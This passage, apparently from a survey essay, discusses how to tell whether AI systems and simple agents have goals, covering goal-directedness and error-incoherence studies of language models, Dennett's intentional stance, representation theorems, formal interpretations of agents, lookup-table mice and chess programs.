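Another approach gives the model a goal. As mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares the model's results with what its abilities would allow. The score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, while the best two make one of 17 cm. To measure the model's capability, the researchers ask it only to estimate the height of one block, then simulate the towers it would build with errors of that size. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm but the model's actual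 towers average 16.2 cm, its score is its actual gain over random towers divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

In other tasks, the model divides blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or builds the towers while random errors and Wikipedia passages interrupt the work. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

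This shortfall may reflect a lack of ability rather than unwillingness. Combining several skills in one long task may be a separate ability, which a model could lack even if it does well on every part.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look only at how models fail. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it might be pursuing the wrong goal, while mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next are harder to explain by any goal. They run a model at least 30 times on each question and divide its error into two parts:

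error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when all mistakes are consistent, to 1, when none are.

For programming tasks, the researchers record whether the model's code passes each test in a set. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a test that the model passes with probability p has an average squared error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). A model that always passes one test and never passes another has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has the same average success rate but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

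Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent but about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning.

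Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences, because choosing "A" or "B" takes one step, while a programming task may take dozens, and an early difference can affect every later step.

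Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of capable AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model whose answers vary may still have goals. If it answers from one of two consistent rankings at random, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, the differences between its answers count as variance even though each answer follows a consistent ranking. Bias can also have causes other than a wrong goal. A model that always says Denver is the third largest American city makes a consistent error, most likely because it has a false belief.

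## What a good fit says about having goals

Suppose that in every test so far, a utility function that depends only on cheese has predicted what a mouse does when an experimenter moves the cheese, rebuilds the floor or adds walls, and no simple rule about smells or turns has done as well. Some philosophers think that behaving this way is all there is to wanting cheese. Others think that wanting is something inside the mouse, and that behaviour is only evidence of it.

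### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody would find by cutting an object open, but it helps to predict how the object will move. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in much the same way, because they describe patterns in what people do.

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, printed as ten black, ten white, and so on. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. If the printer flips some dots at random, the description also has to list the exceptions. That list takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are flipped and about 730 bits if 25% are. At 50% it takes 900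 bits, so the description is no shorter than listing every dot and the pattern is gone.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. An observer could predict everything that happens in the grid from this rule. But someone could build a computer out of these cells, and the computer could play chess. To predict its moves with the rule, the observer would have to track trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. If she treats it as a chess player that wants to win, she only has to find a good move for it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Her predictions will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but they take vastly less computation.

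Dennett rejects the objection that such patterns exist only in the eye of the beholder, because people can profit by betting on real ones. He notes that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see. By this standard, the fitted utilities of language models describe a real pattern in their answers, but they would have been almost useless for betting on how hard the models would work.

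Dennett also thinks these patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what passers-by take the sign to mean than from its colour or lettering.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if something like sentences in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. Dennett answers that a system can follow a rule without representing it. Birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles because evolution favoured wings that did, and birds don't have to represent those principles. Similarly, training could lead a mouse to make moves that serve the goal of getting cheese without giving it any internal representation of that goal.

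Dennett accepts that two different theories of what someone believes and wants can both predict her well, and he thinks that there may be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs. Suppose Brown's theory of Ella implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. For choices between two options, two theories that are each right 90% of the time can disagree in up to 20% of cases. An observer can still reject a theory that needs increasingly strange excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

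### Behaving as if

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against a seemingly more rigorous route to the same conclusion, which identifies the probabilities and utilities that representation theorems derive from someone's preferences with her beliefs and desires. They argue that being able to represent her this way doesn't show that she has those beliefs and desires. One can also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't human.

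They give a stranger example in which all of someone's dispositions to choose stay the same while his mind changes. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and acts to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still chooses to protect her. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but they no longer describe his mind.

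Someone could reply that this is impossible, because desires that never affect any choice aren't desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds an assumption to the theorem. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, they think the evidence is against it. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk, and people often give in to temptation against their own better judgement. If the assumption only stipulates how to use the words "belief" and "desire", they find it uninteresting. They would rather treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions that psychology has to investigate.

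A ranking of options doesn't determine the choice rule behind it either, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000. Suppose Holmes ranks options by expected utility, Σ p × u. He would rank them identically if his confidence b ran from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, with b = 9p + 1, and he ranked options by Σ (b − 1) × u, which is always nine times the expected utility. This difference could be dismissed as a change of scale, unlike the difference between wanting Adler safe and wanting her in danger.

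This is a stronger objection to defining desires by behaviour than to using utility functions for prediction. An economist who wants to predict how many cars people will buy under a lower tax can leave open what goes on in their heads. Thoma's defence of revealed preference fits this use because it keeps preference defined in terms of behaviour. But her prediction relies on the pattern in people's choices continuing under the new tax, and knowing what produces that pattern would help the economist judge whether it will.

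Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts draws a similar distinction between behaviour that looks consistent and a system whose own preferences are consistent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car moves, and an observer could explain either case by saying the couple prefers to stay. But the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off.

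Grace argues that pressure to become consistent acts on the preferences a system actually has, regardless of how well an observer can rationalise its behaviour. Her twitching creature will stop twitching if it has preferences that the twitching doesn't serve and it can notice this and change.

The parked cars are a weaker challenge to Dennett than Holmes is, because the two couples would behave differently in other situations. If the road to the sea were closed, the arguing couple might leave for the mountain at once. A complete policy would include this difference, which is missing from the observed path. Grace also admits it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a creature. She suggests it may depend on whether some part of the mechanism tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is close to Dennett's test, applied to part of the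 system instead of the whole.

### Goals for anything with inputs and outputs

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn Dennett's idea into mathematics. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and assume that an observer knows this for every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then proposes an imaginary environment that responds to the system's outputs and sometimes registers a success that the system can't see. She may attribute this environment to the system, as its beliefs and goal together, if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of at least one success in it. The attribution doesn't depend on the real environment, so the beliefs can be completely false.

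Even with a fixed goal, the same behaviour can fit very different beliefs. Suppose a robot has to get a message through at least once and never receives confirmation. Its first attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeded, only channel A will work from then on, and if it failed, only channel B will. The robot should use channel B for its second attempt, because channel A works only if the message has already arrived. It should make the same choice if it is certain that the first attempt failed.

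An observer can explain this choice by saying either that the robot is now certain its first attempt failed, or that it still thinks the first attempt probably succeeded but sees no value in delivering the message twice. McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds of explanation are always available. If a policy is optimal for some environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for that environment updated as if no success had occurred yet, an update they call value-laden filtering. If the observer instead removes every success after the first from the environment, the attributed beliefs follow the ordinary Bayes' rule.

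They also prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some imaginary environment. In one such environment, a single departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. This applies Shah's recipe to the system's supposed beliefs. A random policy can't be the only optimal one unless the system has limits such as a poor memory. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Her best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An observer who ignores the driver's poor memory may mistake this plan for indifference.

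In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same researchers question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle, as *Agents and Devices* tries to do. Their theorem shows that checking whether some goal fits can't make this distinction. It doesn't refute *Agents and Devices*, though, because that paper compares limited lists of goals and rules and gives each a prior probability. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine which of the permitted goals is the better explanation, and that this part of Dennett's idea is still missing from it.

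### Reading beliefs from internal states

Looking inside a system narrows the choice, though by less than one might hope. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with an internal state that changes with each input and determines each output. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, like the one that MacDermott and colleagues use for their mouse.) The observer proposes a decision problem with hidden states and rewards, and translates each internal state m into a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. Her interpretation has to meet two conditions:

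- After every input that the proposed problem allows, the machine's new state translates into the belief that Bayes' rule gives.
- The machine's output in state m is the best action for an agent with the belief ψ(m).

Suppose a robot mouse keeps a counter that starts at 0. It adds 1 whenever it smells cheese on the right and subtracts 1 whenever it smells cheese on the left. It faces right if the counter is above 0 and left otherwise. The cheese stays on one side. The table shows the probability that the cheese is on the right under three interpretations, all of which meet both conditions.

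| Counter | Mouse faces | Smells are right 80% of the time, and it wants to face the cheese | Smells are right 70% of the time, and it wants to face the cheese | Smells are right 20% of the time, and it wants to face away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | left | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0 | left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | right | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In the last column, the mouse wants the opposite of what it seems to want. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that hates cheese, which had to choose badly to behave as it did, this one reasons and chooses perfectly but believes that its nose misleads it. An observer can reject this interpretation by assuming that the mouse's beliefs about its nose are roughly true. Biehl and Virgo don't assume this, because they want to allow for an agent that reasons consistently from a mistaken picture of the world.

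The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes many real systems that reason only approximately. However, it imposes no conditions on how the machine responds to inputs that are impossible in the proposed problem. If the machine's response to some input doesn't fit an interpretation, a modeller can therefore keep the interpretation by claiming that the machine assigned that input zero probability. The test is informative only if she fixes the problem in advance, which is also true when she can redescribe outcomes.

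### A mouse that looks everything up

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replied to an essay called "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism", among others. Logical behaviourists hold that to have a mental state is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, a lookup table has goals if it is disposed to behave exactly as something with goals would.

The maze has ten by ten squares, with one route between any two of them. One mouse has a map, searches for the route to the cheese and follows it. A second mouse has a list of the correct moves for all 9,900 situations, copied from the first mouse. It only looks up its situation and makes the listed move. Both mice make the same moves and always reach the cheese, so any measure that uses only their policies gives them the same score.

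Compressibility doesn't distinguish the two mice. The same short description, with a map and a goal, predicts every move of both, so by Dennett's test both show the same real pattern. The second mouse's table takes up more memory than the first mouse's map and search program, which makes the second mouse wasteful but doesn't mean it lacks a goal.

The table's origin explains why it contains a pattern. If someone had filled in each of the 9,900 entries by picking one of four moves at random, the chance of getting this table would have been 1 in 4⁹⁹⁰⁰. Something must have selected the moves for leading to cheese, and here it was the first mouse. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the table alone would not count as an agent, but the table together with the copying process could, since a first mouse that wanted water would have produced a different table. But if a goal is a fact about how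 a system works now, having one can't require an origin of this kind. Biehl and Virgo's definition, for example, ignores how a machine came to exist.

It also doesn't exclude tables. Suppose a table lists which way the robot mouse should face after every possible sequence of smells. The table's internal state is the current place in it, and an observer can translate each place into the belief that the smells leading there would justify. Both conditions hold, so the table has beliefs in the same sense as the counter.

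The mice differ in what happens when someone alters them. An engineer can make the first mouse look for water by replacing "cheese" with "water" in one line of its program, which changes every move that has to change for the new goal. Each entry in the second mouse's list controls only one move, so making that mouse go to water could mean rewriting thousands of entries. The policies don't reveal this difference because a policy only covers changes to a system's inputs. A realist can say that the first mouse has a goal because a single part of it sets the target for every decision.

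In practice, the two mice also behave differently when the maze changes. If an experimenter moves a wall, the first mouse can update its map, but the second has no entries for the new maze. The second mouse could have a bigger table, but there are about 6 × 10⁴² mazes of this size with one route between any two squares, and a table for all of them would need more than 10⁴⁶ entries. The program that searches for a route would hardly have to grow.

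So success across a wide range of new situations is strong evidence against a lookup table, even for an observer who sees only behaviour. If the gaps in a table are common, a few tests can be enough to find them. Suppose the table covers 90% of the situations in which the experimenter might place the mouse, and the mouse chooses one of four moves at random in the rest. It then makes the correct move with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925, and its chance of passing 50 independent tests is about 2%. Gaps in rare situations are much harder to find, and those may be the situations that matter.

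If the table covers every situation the mouse will ever meet, saying that it wants cheese is enough to predict its moves, but predicting what it would do in any other situation requires knowing how it works.

### Chess programs outside chess

The February 2026 blog post *Chess bots do not have goals* applies this to real programs. It agrees that "trying to win" explains a chess program's choice among legal moves very well. But the program doesn't look for more games to win, doesn't object if its opponent makes an illegal move and doesn't set traps for weak players. Most of the utility functions that look like "win" on the board would not look like it in the wider world. The post uses "goal" to mean a utility function with a simple description, and argues that "winning" is no longer a good description once one includes everything a program that wanted to win might do.

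An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that chess programs do pursue goals, and that they are safe because they can do so little. The employee said that one could list all their possible outputs in advance and check that none is dangerous. MIRI uses chess programs as an example in an introduction to the risks of AI, and the employee added that the example was only meant to show that AI can outperform people at a cognitive task and pursue one end over many moves.

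The items on the author's list aren't equally good evidence. A program that can only output legal moves has no way to look for more games, so its failure to look shows as little about its goal as a mouse's failure to move cheese it can't reach. Failing to set traps can be better evidence, because a trap is a legal move. Suppose a program is losing and can play a move that a weak opponent will answer wrongly nine times out of ten, though a perfect opponent would punish it. A program whose goal is to beat this opponent should play it. A program that doesn't may be choosing the best move against perfect play, or its goal may be to win but it has no information about its opponent. Telling it how the opponent usually plays would help to separate these explanations, if it can use the information.

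The disagreement is therefore partly about how many kinds of situation a goal has to cover. "It wants to win" is a good model of how the program plays chess, but that fit doesn't show what a more general system trained on chess would do outside the game. The post later argues that even a language model trained to play chess well wouldn't acquire a desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward one. That is a prediction about what training produces, and testing it would require experiments with such models.

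### What internal evidence can add

Altering a system's internals can test whether a particular part acts as a goal, which altering its surroundings can't do. If the first mouse's program contains a line that specifies its target, an engineer can change the line and see whether the mouse heads for the new target in mazes it has never seen. If it does, that would show that the line acts as a goal, because one small change redirects many decisions. Internal evidence could also reveal conflicts like the one in the parked car before they affect behaviour.

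Neural networks have no such hand-written line, so researchers first have to find out what a network's internal activity represents. Arghal and colleagues did this for GPT-OSS-20B by recovering a rough map of the grid, including the goal's position, from its activations. Such a map helps researchers tell whether the model is acting on mistaken beliefs or behaving aimlessly.

A system can represent where something is without wanting to go there. A mouse that avoids cheese needs to know where the cheese is, and so does one that follows a list of moves for each cheese position. To test whether the represented position directs the model's behaviour, an experimenter could overwrite that representation and leave the grid unchanged. If the model then walked to the false position from many starting squares, this would be good evidence that it uses the representation as a target.

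*f3mi's shortform* raises a difficulty with looking for goals in this way. To find a goal in a network, a researcher has to ignore most of the network's detail, but what she can safely ignore depends on what the network is trying to do. She can avoid this circularity by starting with a utility function that predicts the system's behaviour well, which gives her a specific goal to look for. If she finds a candidate in the network and alters it, the utility function also predicts how the behaviour should change.
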